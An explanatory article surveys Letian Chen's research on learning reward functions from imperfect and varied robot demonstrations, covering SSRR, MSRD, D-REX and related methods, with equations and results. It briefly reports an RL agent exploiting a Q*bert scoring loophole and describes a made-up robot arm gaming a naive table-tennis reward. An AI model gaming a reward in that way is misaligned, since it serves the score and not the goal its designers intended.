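# Letian Chen's research on learning human goals from imperfect demonstrations

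## Why a demonstration does not state its maker's goal

Letian "Zac" Chen is a robot-learning researcher who works on learning from demonstration, in which a robot learns a skill from recorded examples of people doing it. *Zac Chen*, a profile on the site of Georgia Tech's CORE Robotics Lab, lists bachelor's degrees in psychology and computer science from Peking University (2018) and a master's in computer science from Georgia Tech (2020). Chen then completed a doctorate at Georgia Tech, advised by Matthew Gombolay; Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Letian Chen* (2025) dates the defence to 15 April 2025. While a student, Chen also interned at Waymo, the driverless-car company, and worked on the motion planner described in *S4-Driver* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Chen continued to work on planning for driverless cars in *MAGNIFIED* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), with several of the same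 Waymo researchers as co-authors.

The aim of the Georgia Tech work is to let people who cannot program teach robots. In *Letian Chen*, a statement on the AI-CARING project's site, Chen names two directions: a robot that adapts to each user without needing masses of data from any one of them, and a robot whose users can mark which of its configurations are safe and which are dangerous. The abstract for the defence includes a criticism of earlier work, which mostly assumed that people all do a task the same way and do it well on their first try. Chen writes as a roboticist about end-users and tasks, so any views on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want) have to be inferred from the papers.

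### Writing a goal down

The papers share with alignment research the problem of value specification, which is how to give a machine an objective that matches what people want. In reinforcement learning, a learner tries things, receives a score for each, and changes its behaviour to score more. The problem arises because somebody has to write the scoring rule.

*Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020), by Chen, Rohan Paleja, Muyleng Ghuy and Gombolay, introduced a method called Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD). Its first paragraph warns that researchers "with the best intentions" can write a reward that leads to behaviour which fails their expectations catastrophically, citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. As a made-up example, suppose a designer wants a robot arm to play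 table tennis and gives it a point whenever the paddle touches the ball. The arm can keep collecting points by bouncing the ball on its own paddle. If the designer instead rewards balls that cross the net, the arm may learn to hit them over the far end of the table. Each correction fixes one flaw in the reward, and the designer finds the next only by watching the arm go wrong.

Demonstrations seem to avoid the need to put a goal into words. Chen and co-authors note, citing earlier research, that people who struggle to define the behaviour they want from a robot can often show it without much trouble. Instead of writing "land the ball on the other side, without breaking the arm, in a way a person could rally against", someone can take hold of the robot's arm and play the shot.

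Some terms are needed to say what the robot then does with the shot. The *state* is the situation at one instant; in the MSRD table-tennis experiment the recordings hold the arm's joint angles, the speeds at which they change, and the position of the ball. An *action* is a command to the joints. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the odds of each action, in every state. The states and actions of one attempt, in order, make up a *trajectory*, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person (or a simulated stand-in) has supplied. A *reward function* R(s, a) scores taking action a in state s. The *return* adds those scores up over the whole trajectory:

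$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning starts from R and looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

### Copying the stroke or inferring its purpose

The simplest use of a demonstration is to copy it. An imitation learner fits a rule from states to actions, so that for a given position of the ball and the arm, the joints move as the person moved them. Chen and co-authors object that such a rule is tied to the conditions of the recording. If the ball feeder runs a little faster, the arm arrives late and ends up in a state that no demonstration covers. The rule's output there is unreliable, and each error takes the arm further from the states in the data and makes the next error worse, a problem roboticists call covariate shift.

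Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover the reward function behind the demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. A reward for landing the ball on the far side still applies when the feeder speeds up, though the old joint movements do not, which is why the authors call the reward "a more transferable and robust definition of the task". The reward transfers only if the learner has recovered the right one, and even then the robot usually has to practise again in the new conditions to benefit from it.

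*MAGNIFIED*, a paper on driverless cars, gives a large-scale example of what copying misses. Chen and colleagues trained PaLI-3, a model that handles both images and text, to write out a car's next eight seconds of motion as a list of coordinates. They first trained it only to imitate logged driving. This method scores each piece of text by its match with the log, so an error that puts the car in a ditch may be penalized no more than a harmless one. The resulting plans overlapped another road user in 10.10% of test cases and left the road in 5.60%. A short round of reinforcement learning, with equal penalties for the two faults, cut those rates to 9.04% and 3.42%.

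But the researchers wrote that reward by hand, which introduced a small version of the specification problem. When they penalised overlaps alone, the off-road rate rose slightly, to 5.88%. They also say that the reward leaves out comfort and the rules of the road, and that they scored the plans against recorded traffic, which could not react. The hand-written reward corrected some of what imitation missed, but someone had to decide what to include in it. IRL is meant to infer that from the data.

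### How the standard method models human error

To work backwards from behaviour to reward, a learner needs an assumption about how people turn goals into behaviour. The crudest one is that they act perfectly. Most of Chen's methods build on a softer assumption, that of maximum-entropy IRL, which makes the probability of a trajectory τ proportional to the exponential of its return:

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

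The learner then searches for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable. Under the formula, a stroke whose return is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose return is five points higher is about 148 times as likely. Strokes with equal returns are equally likely, even if they look different.

Under this formula, people make mistakes at random, and the more reward a mistake loses, the less often they make it. Chen and colleagues list tolerance of non-optimal demonstrations among the framework's advantages. That seems right for occasional slips, since ten good returns and one bad one will still point to a reward for returning the ball. But the formula has no term for a bad habit. If a beginner holds the paddle too open on every shot, the reward that makes those strokes most probable is one for holding the paddle open.

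The scale of a learned reward also mixes up how much a person cares about something with how reliably they can do it. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking of strokes unchanged, so in an ordinary sense the goal is the same. But for two strokes originally one point apart, the predicted odds of the better one rise from 2.7 to 1 to about 22,000 to 1, which describes a demonstrator who almost never makes a mistake.

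There is also a computational obstacle. To turn "proportional to" into an actual probability, the learner must compare a demonstration with every other trajectory that could have happened, and the older methods needed perfect knowledge of the system's dynamics for that. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published in 2018, gets round this with a contest between two parts, and it is the base of most of Chen's methods. One part is a policy that tries to behave like the demonstrators. The other is a discriminator D, which looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from a demonstration:

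$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp(f(s,a))}{\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a|s)}$$

In this formula f is the reward function in training, usually a neural network, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. If exp(f) is 0.6 for some movement of the paddle and the policy makes that movement with probability 0.2, D comes to 0.75, so the movement probably came from a person. Training pushes D towards 1 on demonstrated actions and towards 0 on the policy's own, by minimising

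$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\log D(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

The learner can adjust only f in D, so training raises f for behaviour that people show and lowers it for behaviour that only the robot shows. The policy then trains to increase f, the discriminator trains again on the new behaviour, and these two steps repeat.

When the policy imitates the demonstrators perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than 0.5. The formula gives 0.5 exactly when exp(f) equals π(a|s), that is, when f is the logarithm of the probability of the action. Since the policy then acts as the demonstrators acted, f records how often they take each action in each state. In this basic form, the learned reward describes people's habits. Chen's master's thesis, *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Chen, 2020), credits AIRL with progress in separating the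 reward from the dynamics of the training environment, which matters for reusing the reward elsewhere. But matching the demonstrators does not show whether their habits serve their goal.

### Many goals fit the same stroke

Even with flawless demonstrators, IRL has no unique answer, because infinitely many reward functions explain the same behaviour. This problem is known as reward ambiguity. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every trajectory then has a return of zero, so a perfect topspin scores the same as dropping the paddle. Any demonstration is optimal under this reward, but a robot can't use it to choose between actions.

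The MSRD paper describes two families of methods that rule out a reward of zero everywhere. Maximum-margin methods require the demonstration to earn more than every alternative by some margin, which is impossible if every return is zero. Probabilistic methods, such as maximum-entropy IRL, rule it out because it would make all trajectories equally likely, and a player would then be very unlikely to land nine balls out of ten.

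Several plausible rewards can still fit the same demonstrations. Suppose the robot has ten demonstrations of clean topspin returns. All ten would score highly under a reward for landing the ball, for making it spin forward, or for moving the paddle upwards fast at contact. These rewards lead to different behaviour only in situations outside the recordings. For example, a good player would simply block a hard, flat ball, but a robot with the third reward would still brush upwards.

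Chen observes in the thesis that, despite all the work on this problem, collecting more data is still one of the most effective answers. For example, if some demonstrations land the ball without topspin, the second and third rewards become less plausible. But collecting more data also brings a problem, because more demonstrations usually come from more demonstrators, who differ from one another.

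### A weak topspin and a slice

The thesis is about those differences. It begins by observing that learning from demonstration is moving to everyday users, whose skills and experience vary, and that this breaks the algorithms' "almost universal assumptions" that demonstrations are near-optimal and that everyone does the task in the same way. Chen uses the idea of bounded rationality to explain why these assumptions fail. Nobody can compute the best possible way to swing a racket, so people rely on rules of thumb, which differ from person to person. They also don't know what kind of data a learning algorithm can use.

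The thesis cites a study by Claude Sammut and colleagues in which even skilled pilots flew the same flight plan so differently that it was more practical to learn from a single flight and discard the rest.

The thesis lists five ways demonstrations can vary. Three concern the setting: different environments, different robot bodies, and different but related tasks. Chen leaves those for later and takes up the other two, performance and strategy. If the arm's teacher tries for a topspin but hits a weak one that barely clears the net, the demonstration is *suboptimal*, meaning it achieves the goal less well than is possible. A second teacher might instead hit a slice, which puts backspin on the ball and returns it as reliably as a good topspin. The slice and the good topspin are *heterogeneous* demonstrations, which perform the same task in different styles.

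A learner should treat the two cases differently. It should improve on the feeble topspin, as SSRR, Chen's method for suboptimal demonstrations, tries to do. The slice needs no improvement, but the learner should keep it separate from the topspin. The thesis explains why with the example of a robot that must cross a grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. One demonstrator goes right and then down, the other goes down and then right, and both routes are equally short. A model that can represent only one way of acting can either fit one route and leave out the other, or spread its weight over both and put most of it in between, where neither demonstrator went. With a paddle, a stroke halfway between a slice and a topspin may be one that nobody showed and that does not return the ball.

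A recording often does not show whether a demonstrator fell short of a goal or had a different one, because a demonstration is suboptimal only relative to a goal, and the goal is what the learner is trying to find out. In the MSRD experiment, for example, players deliberately add no spin in a third stroke, the push. A push can look nearly the same as a failed topspin, even though only the push went as the player intended. Chen's methods assume an answer beforehand. SSRR assumes its demonstrations are flawed, while MSRD assumes every demonstrator is close to optimal at the shared task and attributes the remaining differences to style.

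## Learning a goal from demonstrations that fall short of it

A ranking of flawed demonstrations helps a learner infer what a better one would look like, which it can't do just from knowing that they are flawed. If a person sorts ten topspin strokes from worst to best, the learner can look for a reward function that scores them in the same order, then train a policy to score higher than the best of the ten. T-REX, a 2019 method, works this way, but it needs a person to do the sorting, which is tedious and error-prone.

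In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) removed the need for a person to rank the demonstrations. Their method, Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), first copies the demonstrator by plain imitation (behavioural cloning). It then replaces a fraction η of the copy's actions, called the noise level, with random ones. D-REX runs the copy at several noise levels and assumes that noisier trajectories are worse, which gives it as many ranked pairs as it needs. It fits a reward function to those rankings and trains a new policy on that reward.

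The idea is that noise interferes with whatever the demonstrator was trying to do. If a simulated robot's forward speed falls as noise rises, speed is probably part of the goal. If something is equally common at every noise level, the reward doesn't need to include it.

Brown and colleagues prove that performance very probably falls as noise rises, but only under strong assumptions. They assume that each state has one best action, that the copy is equally likely to choose it in every state, and that mistakes do not affect which states come next. With many actions to choose from, a copy that is right 60% of the time then makes mistakes on 40% of steps with no noise, 70% at η = 0.5 and nearly all of them at η = 1. The proof treats all mistakes as equally bad. Performance did fall fairly steadily as noise rose in their tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. Policies trained with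 D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where D-REX averaged −9.5 points and the demonstrator averaged 3.7.

### How much worse, as well as which is worse

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, objected that a ranking throws away the amount of noise. D-REX trains its reward function by minimising

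$$L = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \log \frac{\exp(R(\tau_i))}{\exp(R(\tau_i)) + \exp(R(\tau_j))}$$

where R(τ) is the return of a trajectory and P contains every pair in which τ_i has less noise than τ_j. The noise levels decide which trajectory comes first in each pair, and their values appear nowhere else.

The paper's Theorem 1 works out a consequence for three trajectories with noise levels η₁ < η₂ < η₃ and returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. Hold the outer two returns fixed and ask which r₂ makes the loss smallest. Comparing the middle trajectory with the cleaner one pushes r₂ down, and comparing it with the noisier one pushes r₂ up. Each push weakens as the gap it acts on widens, so they balance when the gaps are equal:

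$$r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_3}{2}$$

This holds wherever η₂ lies. Noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100% give the same middle return as 0%, 1% and 100%.

The theorem assumes that each return can be set independently, but D-REX computes returns with a single network that scores individual states. A trajectory with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as one with none, so it would be difficult for the network to give it half the return. Brown and colleagues also spaced their noise levels roughly evenly, rather than using levels like 0, 1 and 100%. The theorem therefore shows that the loss favours evenly spaced returns, but D-REX won't necessarily learn them.

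How much harm the pull does depends on how performance really falls. Chen and colleagues trained agents on five Atari games and five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, then added noise and measured the true returns. A four-parameter sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, fitted them well:

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + \exp(-k(\eta - x_0))} + y_0$$

The parameter c sets the height of the curve, x₀ its midpoint, k its steepness and y₀ its vertical offset. Across the ten domains and several training algorithms, the average R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) was 0.996, compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. The Atari results are a weak test because a curve with four adjustable parameters is almost certain to fit closely when there are only five noise levels, whereas the MuJoCo tasks had twenty.

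As a made-up example, let c = 100, k = −10, x₀ = 0.3 and y₀ = 0. Noise levels of 0, 0.01, 0.5 and 1 then give returns of about 95.3, 94.8, 11.9 and 0.1. The return barely drops at 1% noise but has lost most of its value at 50%. If the returns at noise levels 0 and 1 were fixed at these values, minimizing the ranking loss would give a return of about 47.7 for either level in between.

### From a rough reward to a smoother one

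In practice, a learner does not have the true returns, so Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), the method Chen and colleagues propose, estimates them in three phases.

It begins by running AIRL on the flawed demonstrations, which yields a first reward function and a first policy. SSRR adds random actions to this policy, much as D-REX does to its copy, and uses the first reward function to score the resulting trajectories. In the second phase it fits the sigmoid to those scores, plotted against noise. In the third it trains a new reward function R_θ so that the return of each noisy trajectory matches the height of the curve at that trajectory's noise level:

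$$L_{\text{SSRR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T} R_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \sigma(\eta)\right)^2\right]$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the final policy on R_θ. The method uses the curve because AIRL may score any single trajectory far too high or too low. The curve is fitted to the scores of all the trajectories, which smooths out these errors as long as they aren't all in the same direction.

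In the simulations, SSRR trains on segments of 50 to 500 steps cut from 1,000-step trajectories, and gives each segment a proportional share of the trajectory's target. For example, a 100-step segment of a trajectory with a target of 60 gets a target of 6. This is reasonable for a robot that repeats one stride, but it fits less well when a task has distinct stages. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) make this point in *SPLASH!* about the similar segments in D-REX.

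The first phase has another weakness. AIRL trains its reward function only to tell demonstrations from the current policy's behaviour, so its scores may mean little in the states that a very noisy policy reaches. Chen and colleagues therefore changed AIRL itself. In their version, Noisy-AIRL, some of the trajectories that the discriminator sees already contain random actions, up to 25% of them in the simulations. Only the second term of the discriminator's loss changes. It becomes

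$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{noisy policy}}[\,w \cdot \log(1-D(s,a))\,], \qquad \text{where } w = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\eta(a|s)}$$

The factor w is an importance weight, the probability of an action under the ordinary policy π divided by its probability under the noisy policy π_η. Suppose there are ten possible actions and η is 0.2. An action that π takes 2% of the time then has a probability of 3.6% under π_η and a weight of about 0.56. One that π takes 82% of the time has a weight of about 1.21. The weights correct for the extra random actions within each state but not for which states the noisy policy visits, so the reward function is also trained on states that only a noisy policy would reach.

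### The scores in 2020

Chen and colleagues compared SSRR with D-REX on three simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, and the four-legged Ant. The demonstrators were simulated agents that the researchers had trained on the ground-truth reward and stopped early, so they were unskilled but had the right goal.

The table gives the average reward correlation over five data sets. Each method learned from noisy trajectories made with Noisy-AIRL and from ones made with behavioural cloning, which D-REX normally uses.

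| Task | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, cloning | D-REX, cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | 0.880 | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.199 | 0.649 | 0.621 |

On Hopper, most of the improvement came from better data. D-REX went from no correlation to a correlation of 0.880 when it learned from Noisy-AIRL's trajectories, and the fitted curve added another 0.06. On Ant, the curve helped far more, but only with the right data, since SSRR scored 0.615 when it used plain AIRL's trajectories.

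D-REX's poor results on Hopper may be partly due to a change in the task. Hopper and Ant normally end a run when the robot falls, so a reward of one point per step would correlate almost perfectly with the true return, even though it doesn't measure forward movement. Chen and colleagues turned off the rule that ends a run after a fall, which made the test of reward learning fairer but also different from the one in which D-REX had beaten its demonstrator on Hopper.

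The policies improved too. From one HalfCheetah demonstration with a return of 1,085, D-REX reached 1,619 and SSRR reached 2,853. From four Hopper demonstrations with an average return of 1,130, D-REX reached 1,574 and SSRR reached 3,298. From ten Ant demonstrations with an average return of 1,157, D-REX reached 2,185 and SSRR reached 3,944.

For both methods, however, the researchers learned five reward functions and trained the policy on the one that correlated best with the ground-truth reward. A real user could not do this, because anyone who had the ground-truth reward would not need to learn one. The policy returns therefore show how each method performs with a well-chosen reward function, and a user who had to choose without the ground-truth reward should expect lower returns. Brown and colleagues similarly reported the best of three training runs.

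The table-tennis test used a real arm, a Sawyer from Rethink Robotics. The researchers guided it by hand through five deliberately weak topspin strokes, slow and with little spin, that only narrowly cleared the net. Random joint speeds were no use for making noisy versions on a real arm, so they added smooth Gaussian disturbances at nine levels. Ten successful strokes by the trained robot were 32% faster than the demonstrations on average. The ball's downward acceleration, their measure of topspin, was 14% higher. (The paper's abstract gives 40% more topspin, presumably after subtracting gravity.)

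The robot succeeded on 75% of its strokes, compared with 20% for a policy trained with AIRL alone. But the speed and spin figures cover only successful strokes, and all five demonstrations had cleared the net. The robot learned to hit better topspin than it was shown, but the test does not establish that it returned the ball more reliably than its teacher.

These results were the best of their kind when they came out in 2020, but D-REX was the only rival method for flawed demonstrations.

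### Beyond the top of the curve

The sigmoid is highest at zero noise, where it gives the estimated return of the AIRL policy, which imitates the demonstrators. SSRR therefore trains its reward function only on targets up to roughly the demonstrators' level, and any improvement on them has to come from extrapolation. On HalfCheetah, the network can learn that return rises with forward speed across the training trajectories, and assign higher rewards to speeds faster than any in the training data. This works if the demonstrator wanted more of the qualities that noise reduces.

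The researchers tested for this with trajectories from agents at every stage of training, some much better than the demonstrations. The high correlations suggest that the learned reward could give high scores to good running that was absent from its training data. But those agents were all trained on the ground-truth reward. Training a policy on the learned reward favours any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that those agents would not produce and that the test set would therefore lack.

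Brown and colleagues show that extrapolation is certain to succeed if the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return by more than the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the best policy's. The second is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, multiplied by 2/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, the multiplier is 200, so if the largest error is 0.1, the demonstrator has to be more than 20 points below the best before the guarantee applies. The condition is therefore easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse. It is sufficient but not necessary, and checking it requires knowing the true reward.

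In the Atari game Q*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. It averaged 22,544 points, while the best demonstration scored 850. This was D-REX's greatest success by the ground-truth reward, but a person who demonstrated the game might not have wanted it to exploit the loophole.

### The mistakes that noise can imitate

Using random actions to represent bad demonstrations also implies a theory of how people go wrong. The SSRR paper cites five sources of bad demonstrations from a 1995 workshop paper by Kaiser, Friedrich and Dillmann: unnecessary actions, incorrect actions, unmotivated actions, situations too limited to generalise from, and a wrong intention. Sakr, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization* that an action is unmotivated when the person is responding to something the robot's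 sensors cannot detect. Chen and colleagues do not say which of the five sources their noise covers.

Noise readily produces unnecessary actions, such as a wobble in the backswing, and careless errors, such as a paddle that arrives late on one shot, but it can't produce a consistent error, such as a beginner holding the paddle too open every time. That habit is already in the AIRL policy at zero noise, and it gets rarer as noise rises, just as the good parts of the stroke do. The curve then sets its highest targets for the trajectories in which the habit is most regular, so the reward function may learn to reward the habit.

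Such habits are probably common. Sakr and colleagues point out that people may repeat an error in every demonstration because they do not understand how the robot learns. They also report Kaiser's observation that incorrect actions are hard to tell from correct ones. In their own study, 27 people guided a robot's arm to press buttons. Some taught well from the start, while others gave poor demonstrations in the first session and improved in the second. The errors in a data set may therefore also depend on the teacher's amount of practice.

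The other three sources are even harder to reproduce with noise. If a player cuts a swing short because a stray ball has rolled into view, the recording shows the short swing but not the reason for it, and random actions cannot supply that reason. Noise does put the robot in situations that the demonstrations missed, but the robot behaves clumsily there and never shows a good recovery. If the demonstrator pursued the wrong goal, SSRR would rank every noisy trajectory by how well it served that goal.

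### Other ways to use a bad example

A year later, in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) themselves criticised random noise. Its effect depends on timing, because random actions do little harm while a robot is idle but a lot during a manoeuvre. Noise also covers only part of the range of bad behaviour. A simulated cheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is, so the learner rarely sees it run backwards, which is worse.

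Their alternative, S3RR, systematically weakens the learner by training several AIRL policies with fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or a stronger penalty on the network's weights, then fits the sigmoid to the results. On HalfCheetah, the weight penalty gave a reward correlation of 0.996 and a policy with a return of 8,022, compared with 1,246 for the best demonstration. On Ant, the policies from all three versions scored around 950, below the demonstrations' average of 1,298, even though one of the reward functions had a correlation of 0.941. So a reward function that accurately rates other agents' trajectories can still produce a poor policy when used for training.

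S3RR also has to assume which degraded policies are worse than others, and that ranking was not always correct. In one set of runs, the policy acted at random with a penalty of 10 but performed well with penalties of 1 and 100. Chen and colleagues conclude that probably no single way of degrading a policy suits every task.

Crowley and colleagues preferred to start from D-REX for their work on a capture-the-flag game for robot boats. They argue that SSRR's adversarial first step takes a lot of computation and does badly on complex problems, and that a curve whose shape the user picks in advance may bias the estimated returns. Their method keeps the noise rankings but discards any pair whose ranking contradicts the game's score or outcome, which removes cases where the noisier boat happened to do better. However, someone has to define the score, which is a little of the work that learning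 from demonstrations was supposed to avoid.

In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) train a learner to produce behaviour that the demonstrator would accept, instead of trying to find the reward behind a flawed demonstration. They start from Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, which holds that people settle for behaviour that is good enough by their own standards. For example, a novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily, but without crashing, may be content with the landing.

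For this it needs a list of costs, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. Its training signal, called subdominance, measures how far a trajectory ξ is from beating a demonstration ξ̃ on every cost by a margin:

$$\text{subdom}(\xi,\tilde{\xi}) = \sum_k \max\left(0,\ \alpha_k\left(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde{\xi})\right) + 1\right)$$

Here f_k is the k-th cost and α_k sets the margin. With α_k = 1, if the demonstration's cost is 5 and the attempt's is 4.5, the penalty is 0.5, and it falls to zero once the attempt's cost is 4 or less. If the total penalty is zero, the attempt is at least as good as the demonstration on every cost, so the demonstrator should accept it however they weigh the costs. The learner therefore doesn't need to know the weights, but it does need to know which costs matter, either from a list someone provides or by learning them from people's comparisons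 between demonstrations.

The approach guards against a danger of extrapolation that T-REX illustrated in a pole-balancing task. T-REX learned to keep the pole up almost perfectly, but it moved the cart far more than the demonstrators had, and by Shah and colleagues' measure its behaviour was almost never certain to be acceptable. Shah and colleagues also tested their method on landings that non-expert players had flown with a game controller. The demonstrations averaged 173 points, and the main version of the method reached 193. Cloning, AIRL and T-REX all had negative scores, but so did three of the other four versions of the new method. The experiments did not include SSRR or D-REX.

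*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every demonstrator mixes good and bad behaviour in unknown proportions. Its algorithm learns to guess who produced each action, and uses the differences between people to separate the two kinds of behaviour. An expert then answers a few questions to identify the good kind. The method needs neither noise nor a list of costs. The bad behaviour need not be random, so the method can in principle detect a regular bad habit, provided that some demonstrators have it more than others. But it assumes a single best policy behind everyone's attempts, so it does not represent one player's slice and another's equally good topspin as separate styles.

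## Separating a shared goal from personal style

Suppose one player returns every ball with a slice and another with topspin. A learner that fits a single reward function to both will confuse the purpose of the stroke with each player's way of making it. Fitting a separate reward to each player avoids this, but each reward then rests on half the data, and the learner still does not know which part of it the players share. MSRD, Chen's 2020 method for heterogeneous demonstrations, fits both parts together. It writes the reward of demonstrator i as a sum:

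$$R_i(s,a) = R_0(s,a) + \alpha_i S_i(s,a)$$

R₀ is the task reward that all the demonstrators share, S_i is the strategy reward for strategy i, and the number α_i sets how much that strategy counts. Chen and colleagues give the example of tennis players who all want to win, though some rush the net after serving and others wait to counter-attack.

MSRD uses one neural network for R₀ and another for each S_i, and trains a separate policy for each strategy. It runs AIRL on each strategy in turn, with R_i as the reward inside the discriminator. Every strategy's data therefore updates R₀, but only strategy i's data updates S_i. The loss adds a penalty on the size of the strategy rewards:

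$$L = \sum_{i}\left[L_D^{(i)} + \alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}\,|S_i(s,a)|\right]$$

Here L_D^(i) is AIRL's discriminator loss for strategy i. Because the penalty applies to S_i and not to R₀, the total loss is lower when R₀ contains whatever the strategies have in common.

The method assumes that demonstrators are nearly optimal at the task and prioritize it over style, which is why it keeps S_i small. It needs a strategy label for every demonstration, and the user has to choose the weights α_i before training. It also assumes that task and style rewards add together. Chen and colleagues defend this by noting that engineers often build rewards by adding terms. The standard Hopper reward, for example, combines forward speed, a bonus for staying up and a penalty on large actions.

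S_i can be any function of state and action, so for any R₀, some S_i makes the sum equal the R_i that fits the data. Separating goal from style therefore depends on the penalty.

### A habit that everyone shares

Adding any function g(s,a) to R₀ and subtracting g/α_i from each S_i leaves every R_i unchanged. The discriminators and policies therefore don't change either, so demonstrations cannot distinguish the two versions. This ambiguity is in addition to the usual reward ambiguity, since it would remain even if each R_i were known exactly.

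Chen and colleagues do not discuss what follows when demonstrators share a habit, but their formula can be applied to three imaginary players, with every α_i set to 1. All three value returning the ball at 1.0. They also share a habit of taking a long backswing, which adds 0.3 to their reward but does not help the return. They disagree about tilting the paddle forwards, which is worth +0.5 to the first player, 0 to the second and −0.5 to the third. A successful stroke with a long backswing and a forward tilt is then worth 1.8, 1.3 and 0.8 to them. Here are two ways to split those rewards:

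| | R₀ | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backswing counted as style | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| Backswing counted as goal | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Both rows fit the players equally well, but the second has the lower penalty, so the method puts the habit in the shared goal. If the three policies make this stroke equally often, setting R₀ to 1.3 gives the lowest possible penalty. A robot trained on R₀ alone would then take long backswings to get the extra 0.3.

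The habit does not have to be universal. If two of the three players have it and tilt plays no part, the rewards are 1.3, 1.3 and 1.0. The penalty is 0.3 if R₀ is 1.3 and 0.6 if R₀ is 1.0, so the penalty still favors 1.3. In *DROID* (2023), Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues describe a similar penalty as a way to make "common knowledge" flow to the task reward. That is useful when the common knowledge is about the task, but the penalty has the same effect on a common habit.

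Other researchers have had to make assumptions to separate a shared reward from specific ones. *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) penalises the squared distance between each task's reward weights and the average, which amounts to a prior belief that the weights follow a bell curve around the average. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) also adds a shared reward to a specific one, but assumes the specific reward is known. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh observe one person doing many tasks, because a single task isn't enough to identify the person's reward. Their method requires the reward for each task to be known, which Chen and colleagues consider unrealistic in most applications.

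Having several demonstrators can help identify a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) cites a result that two experts with different, known discount rates can, in some settings, reveal their reward up to a constant. Those experts share the whole reward, however, whereas MSRD's demonstrators share only part of it. Even *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learns rewards for many tasks together, has to assume a fixed normalisation to identify each one.

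### Demonstrators made to differ

Most of the "people" in these experiments are simulated policies, which researchers train to behave differently from one another. The usual tool comes from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, and goes by the initials DIAYN. It gives each policy a number z, trains a discriminator q to guess z from the state, and rewards the policy for being easy to recognise:

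$$r_z = \log q(z|s) - \log p(z)$$

Here p(z) is the chance of guessing z without seeing the state. With two policies, the reward is about 0.59 for a state where the discriminator gives the right one a 90% probability, and zero for a state that both visit equally often. Trained with this reward alone, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that two policies can be distinguishable because of a slight difference in states without being meaningfully different.

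Chen and colleagues added the task reward to DIAYN's reward so that the simulated demonstrators would also do the task. They also tried their own diversity reward, which favours acting differently from the other policies in the same state. The demonstrators' reward is therefore a task reward plus a diversity reward, the same kind of sum that MSRD assumes. Neither diversity reward encourages behaviour that all the policies share, so nothing in these tests corresponds to the three players' long backswing. The shared part of the reward is just the task, which is the easiest case for the method.

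MSRD did well in that case. On an inverted pendulum, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, Chen and colleagues used 20 strategies, most of which held the pole at different angles. The learned R₀ had a correlation of 0.998 with the ground-truth reward, compared with 0.51 for a single AIRL reward trained on all the strategies. On Hopper, with one strategy that hopped and one that crawled, the correlations were 0.943 for MSRD and 0.89 for AIRL. The large gain on the pendulum makes sense because a single reward trained on so many leaning angles is likely to favour some of them.

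The evidence for the strategy rewards is weaker. Across the 20 pendulum strategies, these rewards had an average correlation of 0.779 with the true diversity rewards, compared with 0.635 for rewards from AIRL trained on each strategy separately. The difference was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.043), but a two-tailed test would give about 0.086. AIRL was also at a disadvantage because its rewards include both task and style but were compared with rewards for style alone. In a separate check, 16 of the 20 strategy rewards were highest for their own strategy's trajectory.

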